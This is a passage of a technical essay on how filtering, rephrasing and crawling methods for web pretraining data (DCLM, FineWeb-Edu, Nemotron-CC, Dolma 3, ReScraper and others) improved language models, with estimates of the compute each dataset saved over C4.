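Li and colleagues trained the classifier on about 400,000 documents, half of them good examples and half random pages from their reproduction of RefinedWeb. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions with answers, and from popular posts on Explain Like I'm Five, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

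The starting pool contained 200 billion documents and 240 trillion tokens. Language detection and rules kept 19.9% of the documents, and deduplication reduced this to 13.7%. The classifier then kept the best tenth of the remainder, or 1.4% of the original documents.

Li and colleagues compared this filter with six others, using models of 1.4 billion parameters trained on 28.8 billion tokens. They applied all the filters to text that had already passed RefinedWeb's rules.

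| Quality filter | What it favors | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 27.5 |
| PageRank | Pages that are likely to have many links to them | 26.1 |
| SemDedup | Pages whose content differs from that of other pages | 27.1 |
| Classifier on embeddings | Pages resembling good examples | 27.2 |
| AskLLM | Pages that a language model calls helpful | 28.6 |
| Perplexity | Pages that a small language model finds predictable | 29.0 |
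| Top-k average logits | Pages whose words are among a small model's likeliest guesses | 29.2 |
| fastText | Pages resembling instructions with answers or simple explanations | 30.2 |

Three of the seven filters did no better than using no filter. fastText scored only about a point higher than the next two, which could be noise, but it also takes much less compute than running a language model over every page.

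The choice of good examples mattered at least as much as the choice of method. In a second test, Li and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens. They used fastText throughout and varied the examples or the share of pages kept.

| Good examples | Share of pages kept | CORE |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHermes 2.5 and Explain Like I'm Five | 10% | 41.0 |
| The same | 15% | 39.8 |
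| The same | 20% | 38.7 |
| Wikipedia, OpenWebText2 and books | 10% | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 10% | 35.7 |
| OpenWebText2 | 10% | 34.7 |

A model of this size trained on the original RefinedWeb, without a classifier, scored 36.9. The classifiers that selected pages resembling Wikipedia or Reddit-linked pages therefore probably did more harm than good, even though both sources have long served as standards of quality. OpenAI had used a similar mixture of examples to filter the data for GPT-3.

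Li and colleagues also compared their filters with human judgments of quality and found that these judgments had only limited value for choosing training data. People can recognize spam, as the FineWeb team did when looking through the 2013 snapshot, but ranking reasonably good pages by how much a model will learn from them seems much harder.

### Choosing examples by experiment

If people can't tell which examples are good, developers can test them by training a model, but this takes a lot of compute. Training a billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens takes about 1,200 H100 hours, and developing a classifier may involve comparing dozens of candidate sets. For Ultra-FineWeb, Wang and colleagues reduced each test to about 110 hours by reusing one almost fully trained model. They continued its training for 10 billion tokens, with the candidate text as 30% of the data, and measured how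 much its scores improved.

They used this test to choose good examples from sources including textbooks, highly graded web pages, instruction data and synthetic educational text. They then trained a fastText classifier on 600,000 documents. To make the classifier less dependent on the quirks of one dataset, they took the ordinary examples from several, including C4, Dolma and The Pile.

Models with 1.2 billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens, averaged 42.3 on nine English benchmarks with FineWeb, 44.6 with FineWeb-Edu and 45.9 with Ultra-FineWeb. When Chinese text and code made up 40% of the training data, Ultra-FineWeb's lead over FineWeb-Edu on the English tests fell from 1.3 points to 0.5. Wang and colleagues tried to improve Ultra-FineWeb's classifier by retraining it on data it had selected. The first retraining raised the average by about a point, but the second slightly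 lowered it.

### Why Nemotron-CC kept more text

FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline both discard about 90% of the text that had already passed the rule-based filters. That leaves enough for a short training run. *OPEN-1B* (2026), for example, describes a model trained on about 450 billion tokens, most of them still from these two datasets. But Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15 trillion tokens. A run that long on DCLM-Baseline alone, which has about 1 trillion unique tokens, would repeat each text about 15 times on average, and earlier research had found diminishing returns from repetition after about four passes.

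Su and colleagues therefore built Nemotron-CC to hold as much good text as possible. It has 4.4 trillion unique tokens of original text, more than four times as many as DCLM-Baseline, plus 1.9 trillion tokens of rephrased text. Three changes to the usual pipeline made this possible.

The first was to combine classifiers. Su and colleagues compared the documents that the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers rated highly in one snapshot of Common Crawl. Of the 11.4 million documents that at least one classifier rated highly, only 10% got high ratings from both. The two classifiers evidently measure different qualities, so a dataset filtered with only one misses most of what the other would keep.

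Nemotron-CC uses DCLM's classifier and two new ones, trained to reproduce the educational grades given by Mixtral 8x22B and NVIDIA's own Nemotron-4 340B. Each classifier ranks all documents and divides them into 20 equal groups, numbered 0 to 19. A document's final score is the highest of its three group numbers.

The three classifiers each labeled between 9% and 14% of the text as high quality, and together they labeled 25%. Some of the increase is automatic, because the combined score is the highest of the three. But models trained on the larger selection did at least as well, averaging 59.4 over ten tasks, compared with 58.0 to 58.4 for models trained on a single classifier's selection.

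Ultra-FineWeb tested the opposite approach, keeping only pages that several classifiers agreed on, and the average score rose by a further 0.4 points. Requiring agreement may therefore give better text for a short training run, while taking the maximum score provides enough text for a long one.

The second change was to stop applying the handwritten rules to high-quality pages. The usual rules removed 18% of the text that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated highly. In tests with 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens, exempting high-quality pages raised MMLU from 54.1% to 57.5%, while the average of the other tasks hardly changed. Su and colleagues also switched to a text extractor that keeps more of each page. Together, the new extractor and the exemption yielded over 50% more high-quality text than the stricter extractor with the rules applied.

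Finally, they tested how each of the 20 groups of text affected training. They took an 8-billion-parameter model that was 70% trained and continued its training on each group in turn, much as Wang and colleagues later tested examples. They used the results to sort the groups into five quality levels, the top two of which contain about a quarter of the original text. Developers can choose how much of each level to use.

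### Dolma 3 repeats good pages on purpose

The Allen Institute for AI dealt with the shortage differently in Dolma 3, the successor to Dolma. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), rules reduced 253 billion web documents to 39 billion, and three rounds of deduplication left 9.7 billion. The first round removed exact copies, the second used MinHash to remove near-duplicates, and the third cut long passages that recur across pages.

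Such strict deduplication across all snapshots had failed for FineWeb. Dolma 3's developers accepted that it would discard a weak sign of quality, a high number of copies, and planned to deliberately repeat only the best pages later. One classifier sorts the pages into 24 topics, and a fastText classifier trained on DCLM's good examples and chatbot conversations ranks the pages within each topic. This divides the web text into 480 groups, 20 levels of quality for each topic, and the developers could set the share of each group separately. The final mixture has about 6 trillion tokens, with 76% from web pages and 14% from academic PDFs that the developers collected with their own crawler.

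### Rephrasing in Nemotron-CC

The rephrased part of Nemotron-CC also addresses the shortage. A language model rewrites existing pages. Most of the facts come from the original page, so a fairly small model can do the rewriting. Su and colleagues used Mistral NeMo, which has 12 billion parameters, and gave it different tasks for low-quality and high-quality pages.

| Original pages | Task | New text (billions of tokens) |
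|---|---|---|
| Low quality | Rewrite in the style of Wikipedia | 336 |
| High quality | Rewrite in the style of Wikipedia | 373 |
| High quality | Write varied questions with answers | 500 |
| High quality | Condense into a short, clear passage | 158 |
| High quality | Extract the knowledge and leave out the rest | 304 |
| High quality | List the key information | 203 |

Su and colleagues rewrote bad pages to remove errors and clutter, and good pages to present the same knowledge in new words, so that a model could train on it several times without repeating the same text. The rewriting model tended to oversimplify long passages, so they first split pages into short segments.

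Nemotron-CC tested rephrasing on both low-quality and high-quality pages, using 8-billion-parameter models trained on a trillion tokens. Rephrasing the low-quality pages raised the average over ten tasks from 52.5 to 54.0, although MMLU fell by about a point. A second mixture repeated the high-quality pages eight times, and replacing four of the repetitions with rephrased text raised the average from 55.8 to 56.7. Without any rephrasing, the second mixture scored 3.3 points more than the first, mainly because it contained more high-quality pages, so selection raised scores more than rephrasing did in these tests.

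Su and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten text was accurate, and they suggest that added errors might explain the declines on some tasks. The rewritten text is still good enough to train on alone. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) compares 7-billion-parameter models trained on parts of Nemotron-CC. The model trained only on synthetic text averaged 60.6 over ten tasks, and the model trained on a mixture of high-quality original pages and generated questions and answers averaged 61.3.

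*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) extends the method with Nemotron-CC-v2.1, which adds 2.5 trillion tokens. Most of these, 2.1 trillion, come from rephrasing pages of the second-highest quality level, which NVIDIA had not rephrased before. NVIDIA also translated pages from nine languages into English and scored them with the Nemotron-CC classifiers. During training, the developers noticed that the classifiers were giving high scores to some translated advertisements and everyday conversations, so a classifier that works on ordinary web pages can evidently fail on other kinds of text. Before the release, they had a language model filter the text again, which removed about 11% of the tokens and slightly improved benchmark scores.

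Some newer synthetic datasets target particular skills. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) lists a legal collection that raised the average score on a version of LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, from 64.6 to 74.7 in one experiment. Other developers now build on NVIDIA's datasets. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model trained mostly on public data, with NVIDIA's datasets as the base and additions from Dolma 3 and other open collections.

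### What makes rephrasing work?

Each of these projects tested its own method against its own baseline. In April 2026, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues published the first broad comparison, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens, normally half original text and half rephrased, and changed one element at a time. The original text was a highly graded part of FineWeb, which also supplied the pages for rewriting. The scores below are averages over 12 benchmarks, with Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, as the rewriter.

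| Training data | Source of the prompt | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original text only, highly graded FineWeb | | 11.8 |
| Original text only, DCLM | | 13.8 |
| Extracted knowledge | Nemotron-CC | 11.8 |
| Summary | BeyondWeb | 13.0 |
| List of key information | Nemotron-CC | 13.1 |
| Wikipedia style | Nemotron-CC | 13.1 |
| Condensed passage | Nemotron-CC | 13.2 |
| Guided rewrite | REWIRE | 13.7 |
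| Continuation of the text | BeyondWeb | 13.7 |
| Questions with answers | Nemotron-CC | 14.6 |
| Tutorial | New | 14.3 |
| List of frequent questions | New | 14.5 |
| Table with a question | New | 14.8 |
| Mathematical word problem | New | 15.3 |

Almost every prompt improved on the FineWeb text it started from, but only one of the eight older prompts clearly beat unmodified DCLM text. REWIRE is a method for improving low-quality pages, and BeyondWeb is a synthetic dataset from DatologyAI, a data-curation company. Niklaus and colleagues tested BeyondWeb's prompts but not DatologyAI's full process, so the table can't be used to judge the company's claims about the dataset.

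The four new prompts all turn a page into clearly structured teaching material. Scores varied by 0.2 to 0.5 points across repeated runs, so the leads of the mathematics and table prompts over DCLM are unlikely to be due to chance. But much of the gain comes from reading comprehension, and scores for common sense fall.

The size of the rewriting model mattered surprisingly little. With the mathematics prompt, the score rose from 13.8 to 15.3 when the rewriter grew from 270 million to 1 billion parameters, but a 27-billion-parameter rewriter scored 14.8. The pattern was similar when the model being trained had 6.2 billion parameters. More complicated instructions may need a larger rewriter, since the guided rewrite improved with a 4-billion-parameter rewriter.

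The choice of model family had a larger effect. SmolLM2, from Hugging Face, averaged 16.6 over the four new prompts, while the five other families averaged between 14.5 and 15.5. In a sample of 1,000 mathematics problems, SmolLM2 gave a complete solution to only 68%, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 always followed the instructions. But Qwen 3's outputs were repetitive. In a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 began in exactly the same way. Niklaus and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than a consistent format. However, SmolLM2's developers had also trained it specifically to rewrite text, which may account for part of its lead.

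Replacing all the original text with rephrased text lowered the score for all four new prompts, by 2 points for tutorials but by only 0.1 for mathematics. The quality of the pages to be rewritten mattered less, as long as the original half of the mixture was good. A model trained on a mixture that included tutorials made from FineWeb's lowest-graded pages scored 13.0, while one trained on highly graded pages alone scored 11.8. Rephrasing can therefore produce useful training data from pages that a classifier would discard.

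The team used these results to make FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens that SmolLM2 wrote from FineWeb pages with the four new prompts. The tables, its best part, scored 17.2 when mixed with original text.

### Replacing the rules with a small model

All these datasets still use a program with fixed rules to extract the text from each page before any classifier is applied, and most also use handwritten filters. These filters make many mistakes. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) had a large language model check 5,000 pages. Depending on the rule, the model rated 31% to 65% of the dropped pages as worth keeping.

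ReScraper replaces the extraction program and the filters with one language model of 0.6 billion parameters. The model receives all the visible text of a page, with the lines numbered. It first lists the lines to remove, such as menus, then chooses one of four actions: keep the rest, delete the page, cut further lines or phrases, or rewrite the page. The output is usually short because the model writes out new text only when it rewrites.

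Yu and colleagues trained it on 1.4 million examples from three larger or more specialized models. The first separated the main text from the menus, and the second marked what to keep, cut or delete. The third rewrote pages that the second had deleted but that the FineWeb-Edu classifier rated as somewhat educational.

For the test, they cleaned the same 18 million pages with several methods and trained models at DCLM's three smallest scales. UltraX is another small model that edits pages, and DataOrchestra uses several models together. The last three columns give CORE scores by the size of the trained model.

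| Cleaning method | Tokens left (billions) | 0.4 billion parameters | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction only | 17.7 | 13.3 | 22.5 | 28.0 |
| C4's rules | 5.1 | 13.7 | 21.4 | 24.1 |
| RefinedWeb's rules | 7.0 | 12.6 | 25.3 | 30.1 |
| FineWeb's rules | 5.2 | 14.7 | 23.0 | 27.9 |
| UltraX | 10.8 | 13.9 | 26.2 | 30.6 |
| DataOrchestra | 13.6 | 14.6 | 25.6 | 30.7 |
| ReScraper | 7.4 | 15.3 | 27.3 | 31.8 |

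ReScraper beat the next best method by 0.7 to 1.2 points. A single lead of that size could be noise, but a lead at all three scales is more convincing. In the largest test, the C4 and FineWeb rules did worse than no filtering, probably because they left so little text. The largest model was trained on 56 billion tokens, which took 11 passes through C4's selection. ReScraper's selection took about 7.5 passes and still gave the best result.

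Yu and colleagues switched off ReScraper's actions one at a time in the middle-sized test. Leaving the menus in place lowered the score by 4.5 points, keeping the pages marked for deletion lowered it by 2.4, dropping the rewritten pages by 2.1, and skipping the smaller cuts by 0.7. The researchers did not compare ReScraper with a strict quality classifier such as DCLM's. ReScraper does a different job, and developers could use both.

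### Choosing which pages to download

Curation normally starts with whatever Common Crawl has collected. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, October 2026) examined whether the crawler itself could find better text. Ostendorff, who works at the Common Crawl Foundation, scored 3 million pages from 533,000 websites with ten classifiers, including those of DCLM and Nemotron-CC. Differences between websites accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in scores, depending on the classifier, and differences between pages of the same site accounted for the rest. A few pages can therefore indicate whether the rest of a site is worth downloading.

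The proposed crawler downloads three pages from each site, scores them, and then spends the rest of its budget on the sites with the best samples. In simulations on pages that Common Crawl had already collected, it found up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per download as crawling every site to the same depth. The advantage was largest for small budgets and fell to 1.7 times for large ones. Prioritizing sites central to the web's link network, as Common Crawl does, brought almost no improvement.

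Ostendorff also found that Common Crawl does not cover good sites more fully than bad ones. One crawl from early 2024 did not download an estimated 58 million high-quality pages whose addresses it already had, or about 58 billion tokens at 1,000 tokens per page. Extending the estimate to more than 100 past crawls gives roughly 6 trillion tokens, but many of these pages would be copies of each other or of text already in the archive. The estimate also assumes that a site's missing pages are as good as its collected ones. Ostendorff has not yet run a crawler that targets high-quality pages on the live web or trained a model on what it would collect.

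## How much compute did each new dataset save?

The best evidence comes from the DCLM team, which trained the same models on six public datasets. Its results suggest that reaching the same score takes about a sixth as much compute with DCLM-Baseline, released in June 2024, as with C4. Almost all of this saving came from datasets released in 2023 and 2024.

### DCLM's two sets of scores

DCLM's fullest comparison of large runs uses a model with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 138 billion tokens. Li and colleagues published two sets of CORE scores for this setting because they improved the training recipe partway through the project. They ran the first comparisons with a low learning rate, so each training step changed the parameters only slightly. They then tested higher rates and a weaker weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters toward zero), and kept the better settings.

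| Training data | CORE, early settings | CORE, tuned settings |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 34.2 | 37.1 |
| Dolma | 35.0 | 38.2 |
| RedPajama | 35.3 | 37.8 |
| RefinedWeb | 36.9 | 39.7 |
| FineWeb-Edu | not reported | 38.7 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 41.0 | 44.8 |

DCLM-Baseline has a third score, 44.1, from an intermediate learning rate. The paper lists FineWeb-Edu's 38.7 next to that score, so the 38.7 may come from the same rate and be slightly too low for the last column.

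The paper's main text gives 34.2 for C4 and 44.1 for DCLM-Baseline, but about 3 points of that 9.9-point gap come from DCLM-Baseline's better settings. With the same settings for both datasets, the gap is 6.8 points with the early settings and 7.7 with the tuned ones.

### Converting points into compute

Li and colleagues did not convert these gaps into compute, so the savings below are original estimates from their scores. If doubling the compute raises the score by s points, then a gap of g points is worth a factor of

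saving = 2^(g/s).

Two pairs of runs each give a value for s, the number of CORE points gained per doubling of training tokens. When Li and colleagues doubled the training tokens to 276 billion, CORE rose by 3.2 points with FineWeb-Edu (from 38.7 to 41.9) and by 4.8 points with DCLM-Baseline (from 44.1 to 48.9). At 4.8 points per doubling, the apparent gap of 9.9 points equals about 2.1 doublings, or a factor of 4.2. At 3.2 points per doubling, it equals about 3.1 doublings, or a factor of 8.5.

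| C4 score | DCLM-Baseline score | Gap | Saving at 4.8 points per doubling | Saving at 3.2 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34.2 (early) | 44.1 (intermediate) | 9.9 | 4.2× | 8.5× |
| 34.2 (early) | 41.0 (early) | 6.8 | 2.7× | 4.4× |
| 37.1 (tuned) | 44.8 (tuned) | 7.7 | 3.0× | 5.3× |

C4 and DCLM-Baseline came out four years and eight months apart. The mixed comparison in the first row therefore implies that better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6 a year. The two fair comparisons imply a factor of 1.2 to 1.4 a year.

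But this calculation takes both values of s from newer datasets, even though a compute-equivalent gain depends on how much extra compute the *old* data would need. Li and colleagues did not double the tokens for C4.

Their smaller models offer a way around the problem. A model with 2.8 billion parameters, trained on 56 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, scored 37.1. That is exactly what the 6.9-billion-parameter model scored with C4. The smaller run took 9.4 × 10²⁰ FLOP and the larger one 5.7 × 10²¹, so the saving is

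(5.7 × 10²¹) / (9.4 × 10²⁰) ≈ 6.1.

This estimate needs no assumption about s. The two models also had almost the same average across all 53 DCLM tasks, 20.0 for the smaller and 19.8 for the larger, so the match is not limited to CORE. A factor of 6.1 over the whole period is a factor of about 1.5 per year. The total is higher than the fair estimates in the table because models trained on C4 improve more slowly than models trained on the newer datasets, gaining only about 2.5 points per doubling between these two model sizes.

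The match depends on good settings for both models, since DCLM fixes the recipe separately for each size. With the early, poorly tuned settings, the large C4 model scored only 34.2. A line through DCLM-Baseline's scores at the smaller sizes reaches 34.2 at about 5.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, so the same method would have given a saving of 11x, nearly twice the estimate with good settings.

Noise also makes the estimate uncertain. On C4's curve, gaining one CORE point at this scale takes about 30% more compute, so a one-point error in the gap would move the estimate to 4.6x or 8x.

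The saving also varies with the size of the run. Drawing straight lines between C4's scores gives a rough estimate of DCLM-Baseline's saving, which is 3.1x for the 412-million-parameter model, 3.7x for the 1.4-billion-parameter model and 6.1x for the 2.8-billion-parameter model. The geometric mean of the three is about 4x. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* describes a more thorough method, which fits a curve to each dataset's scores and compares the compute at many levels of performance, but DCLM has too few runs per dataset for that.

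### Little before 2023, much in 2023 and 2024

The table below applies the same approach to the other datasets. It estimates how much compute it takes to reach 37.1, the score of the 6.9-billion-parameter C4 model, when training on each dataset. For most datasets, the estimate comes from a straight line between the scores at 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with compute on a logarithmic scale. FineWeb-Edu has no score at 2.8 billion, so its line starts at 1.4 billion.

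| Training data | Date | Compute to reach 37.1 (10²¹ FLOP) | Saving over C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | October 2019 | 5.7 | 1× |
| RedPajama | 2023 | 4.7 | 1.2× |
| RefinedWeb | June 2023 | 2.8 | 2.1× |
| Dolma | 2024 | 4.2 | 1.3× |
| FineWeb-Edu | June 2024 | 3.8 | 1.5× |
| DCLM-Baseline | June 2024 | 0.94 | 6.1× |

The series has nothing between 2019 and 2023 because DCLM did not test The Pile. Other experiments suggest that The Pile would not have raised the line. In RefinedWeb's experiments, models trained on The Pile scored about 2 points lower than models trained on C4. Penedo and colleagues still found C4 hard to beat in 2024, and FineWeb surpassed it only after they added three rules of their own to the pipeline. So C4, which Google released in 2019, was probably the best public dataset for general benchmarks for over three years.

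The savings from RedPajama and Dolma are too small to distinguish from noise, because they come from gaps of 0.7 and 1.1 points. RefinedWeb's 2.1x saving is larger, and its cleaner text extraction may explain part of it. But in the RefinedWeb paper's own tests, the dataset led C4 by at most half a point, so its place in the series is less certain than it looks in the table.

The largest increase came between June 2023 and June 2024, when the best saving rose almost threefold, from 2.1x to 6.1x. Most of that increase came from the fastText classifier. At the intermediate learning rate, the 6.9-billion-parameter model scored 39.7 when trained on DCLM's text before the classifier filtered it and 44.1 when trained on the filtered text. On DCLM-Baseline's curve, a gain of that size takes about 2.8 times the compute.

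FineWeb-Edu's 1.5x looks small for a dataset that its makers found clearly better than other public web data, but the size of its advantage depends heavily on the test. In Penedo and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens. A model trained on Matrix, the next best dataset on that test, needed about 300 billion, or eight times as many. CORE covers a much wider range of tasks than MMLU, and FineWeb-Edu's position on it also changes with scale. It had the highest score of DCLM's six datasets at 412 million parameters but was a point behind RefinedWeb at 6.9 billion.

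These estimates leave out the benefit of the newer datasets' size. C4 holds roughly 160 billion tokens, so DCLM's run of 138 billion tokens used almost all of it once. A much longer run would have to repeat C4 many times, while FineWeb and DCLM-Baseline have trillions of tokens. In such a run, the newer datasets would probably save more compute than the table shows, even if their text were no better page for page.

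### How far the recipe changes the answer

Using the same training recipe for every dataset removes one source of error, but the choice of recipe still affects the result. Li and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4, RedPajama and DCLM-Baseline with five combinations of learning rate and weight decay.

| Settings | C4 | RedPajama | DCLM-Baseline | DCLM-Baseline's lead over C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
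| Standard | 23.7 | 25.7 | 30.2 | 6.5 |
| Learning rate ten times lower | 22.1 | 23.0 | 26.3 | 4.2 |
| Learning rate ten times higher | 22.7 | 26.0 | 29.0 | 6.3 |
| Weight decay ten times lower | 21.8 | 23.0 | 28.3 | 6.5 |
| Weight decay ten times higher | 21.8 | 22.5 | 27.1 | 5.3 |

The ranking was the same every time, but DCLM-Baseline's lead over C4 varied by more than two points. When the team changed the learning rate, they also adjusted the weight decay to keep the product of the two constant.

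Results were similar for the larger models, where the classifier raised CORE by 2.7 points with the early settings and by 4.4 with the intermediate learning rate. A poor training recipe seems to reduce the gain from better data, so researchers who test a new dataset with an outdated recipe may underestimate it.

Li and colleagues also changed the architecture to a variant modeled on Google's Gemma and to Mamba, which works quite differently from a Transformer. Datasets that did well with the standard architecture generally did well with the other two. The ranking of the datasets is therefore much more certain than the size of any one saving.

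### Nemotron-CC's comparison

DCLM's comparison ends in mid-2024. To evaluate the next dataset, Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens each and averaged each model's scores over ten tasks. They also tested Nemotron-CC-HQ, a 1.1-trillion-token subset that combines the highest-scoring original pages with the generated questions and answers.

| Web data | Average of ten tasks | MMLU |
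|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 53.2 | 42.9 |
| FineWeb-Edu, with a lower cutoff | 53.2 | 42.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 57.0 | 53.4 |
| Nemotron-CC, complete | 57.8 | 53.0 |
| Nemotron-CC-HQ | 60.1 | 59.0 |

73% of the training tokens came from the dataset under test. The other 27% were the same code, books, papers, patents and Wikipedia text in every run, which probably makes the differences between the web datasets look smaller than they are.

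All five runs used the same amount of compute, so the table does not reveal how much compute a point is worth. One rough solution is to borrow the exchange rate from DCLM. In Su and colleagues' table, DCLM-Baseline leads FineWeb-Edu by 3.8 points. In DCLM's experiments, DCLM-Baseline needed about 4.2 times less compute than FineWeb-Edu to reach FineWeb-Edu's score at 6.9 billion parameters. If 3.8 points are worth a factor of 4.2, then Nemotron-CC-HQ's lead of 3.1 points over DCLM-Baseline is worth

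4.2^(3.1/3.8) ≈ 3.2.

A threefold saving in the six months after DCLM-Baseline would be faster progress than in any earlier part of the series, but the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two. It assumes that the exchange rate is the same for different tests and for a run about seven times as long. The exchange rate may also be wrong because of repetition. FineWeb-Edu has only about 0.2 trillion unique tokens, and each model trained on 0.73 trillion tokens from the dataset under test. Repeating the data may have hurt FineWeb-Edu's results, which would explain part of the gap between it and DCLM-Baseline in this table.

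The complete Nemotron-CC beat DCLM-Baseline by only 0.8 points and did slightly worse on MMLU. But a trillion-token run is too short to use all 4.4 trillion of the dataset's unique tokens, so the comparison is weak evidence about their value.

Rephrasing also takes compute that this kind of saving leaves out. Su and colleagues used a 12-billion-parameter model to read about 450 billion tokens of good pages and turn them into about 500 billion tokens of questions, answers and source text. At two operations per parameter per token, that took up to 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, nearly half the 4.8 × 10²² needed to train one of the test models. Filtering with fastText takes almost no compute by comparison.

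### open-sci-ref's eight datasets

In September 2025, Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues published a comparison that includes both the oldest and the newest of these datasets, *open-sci-ref-0.01* (2025). They trained models with 0.13, 0.4, 1.3 and 1.7 billion parameters on eight datasets:

- C4
- The Pile
- SlimPajama, a deduplicated version of RedPajama
- the English part of HPLT 2.0, a large multilingual web dataset
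- Common Corpus, a multilingual collection that nobody had filtered for this purpose
- FineWeb-Edu
- DCLM-Baseline
- Nemotron-CC-HQ

All the models were trained with the same recipe, and their scores were averaged over 11 tests. Nemotron-CC-HQ came first, followed by DCLM-Baseline and FineWeb-Edu. The order of the best datasets was the same at all four model sizes, and the gaps grew with model size. The order also matches the one in Su and colleagues' table.

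The difference between the datasets is much less clear. When Nezhurina and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, the average score was 0.548 for C4 and 0.549 for FineWeb-Edu, so nearly five years of work had produced almost no gain on this measure. Hugging Face had trained models of the same size on the same two datasets for the FineWeb project, with a different recipe and 350 billion tokens. On the same tests, Nezhurina and colleagues measured 0.506 for Hugging Face's C4 model and 0.541 for its FineWeb-Edu model. Their own recipe improved the C4 result by 4 points and the FineWeb-Edu result by less than one, which almost eliminated the gap.

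The gap between the DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC-HQ models can't be converted into a compute saving. Raising the training tokens for FineWeb-Edu from 300 billion to a trillion, or 3.3 times the compute, increased the average score only from 0.55 to 0.56. At a trillion tokens, the DCLM-Baseline model scored 0.57 and the Nemotron-CC-HQ model 0.66. If each 0.01 requires 3.3 times the compute, the gap of 0.09 would require 3.3^9, or roughly 50,000, times the compute, which is more than any dataset saves. Most of the gap comes from two multiple-choice tests on which the DCLM-Baseline model still scored at about chance.

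### The comparison with SmolLM2

Nezhurina and colleagues also compared their models with existing ones of similar size. Their model trained on Nemotron-CC-HQ matched the average score of SmolLM2, Hugging Face's 1.7-billion-parameter model, with about one-eleventh of the compute. That figure is correct, but it does not measure how much compute the data saved.

| Model | Main training data | Tokens (trillions) | Compute (10²¹ FLOP) | Average of 11 tests |
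|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Hugging Face's own mixture | 11 | 113 | 0.66 |
| DCLM-1B | DCLM-Baseline, code and mathematics | 4 | 34 | 0.66 |
| open-sci-ref 1.7B | Nemotron-CC-HQ | 1 | 10 | 0.66 |
| open-sci-ref 1.7B | DCLM-Baseline | 1 | 10 | 0.57 |
| open-sci-ref 1.7B | FineWeb-Edu | 0.3 | 3.1 | 0.55 |
| EuroLLM-1.7B | Multilingual, with FineWeb-Edu as a core part | 4 | 41 | 0.52 |

One problem is that SmolLM2 is heavily overtrained for its size. DCLM's standard runs use about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research found to be close to compute-optimal. SmolLM2 used almost 6,500. Developers often accept this inefficiency because a small model is cheaper to run after training. But a larger model trained on fewer tokens from the same data would probably have reached 0.66 with much less compute than SmolLM2, and a compute-equivalent gain should compare the new run with that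 more efficient one. The open-sci-ref model is overtrained too, but its ratio of nearly 600 tokens per parameter is about an eleventh of SmolLM2's.

The training recipes also differ. Nezhurina and colleagues trained in a single stage with their own settings, so the ratio includes the effect of those settings. For example, an open-sci-ref model trained on 300 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu outscored EuroLLM, a model for European languages, with one-thirteenth of the compute. But FineWeb-Edu was also a core part of EuroLLM's training data, so better English web text cannot explain a ratio that large. EuroLLM also spent up to half its tokens on other languages and used a different recipe.

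DCLM-1B is a more useful reference point. It matched SmolLM2 with 3.4 times less compute, so mid-2024 data was already enough to achieve a good part of the elevenfold ratio. The Nemotron-CC-HQ model then needed 3.3 times less compute than DCLM-1B. This is close to the 3.2x estimated from Su and colleagues' table, but the agreement may be a coincidence, since DCLM-1B is also overtrained and uses yet another recipe.

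### Joining the experiments

Four experiments with fixed recipes cover most of the series between them, but none covers all of it.

| Experiment | Largest model and tokens per run | C4 | The Pile | RefinedWeb | FineWeb-Edu | DCLM-Baseline | Nemotron-CC-HQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | 1.7 billion, 350 billion tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| DCLM | 6.9 billion, 138 to 276 billion tokens | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
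| Nemotron-CC | 8 billion, 1 trillion tokens | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| open-sci-ref | 1.7 billion, up to 1 trillion tokens | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

FineWeb-Edu is the only dataset in all four comparisons. None of them includes OpenWebText, from the start of the series, or later datasets such as Ultra-FineWeb, Dolma 3 and FinePhrase. The FineWeb paper covers the widest range, ten public datasets besides its own two, but presents most of the results as graphs. Only open-sci-ref includes both C4 and Nemotron-CC-HQ, and its scores can't be converted into compute savings.

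An estimate for the whole series therefore has to combine two experiments. DCLM gives a compute saving of 6.1x from C4 to DCLM-Baseline, and the borrowed exchange rate gives 3.2x from DCLM-Baseline to Nemotron-CC-HQ. Multiplying them gives an estimated saving of about 20x between October 2019 and December 2024, or 1.8x a year.

The errors multiply too. If the first step is between 4.6x and 8x, and the second between 1.6x and 6.4x, the total could be from 7x to 50x, and the yearly rate from 1.5x to 2.1x. The joined figure also assumes the two savings would combine fully in a single run, which nobody has tested on a common scale. In *pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han avoid joining separate estimates by training their own models on a public corpus from each year between 2019 and 2025, but they use at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, about half the compute of DCLM's smallest standard run.

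## Did data save more compute than architecture and optimizers?

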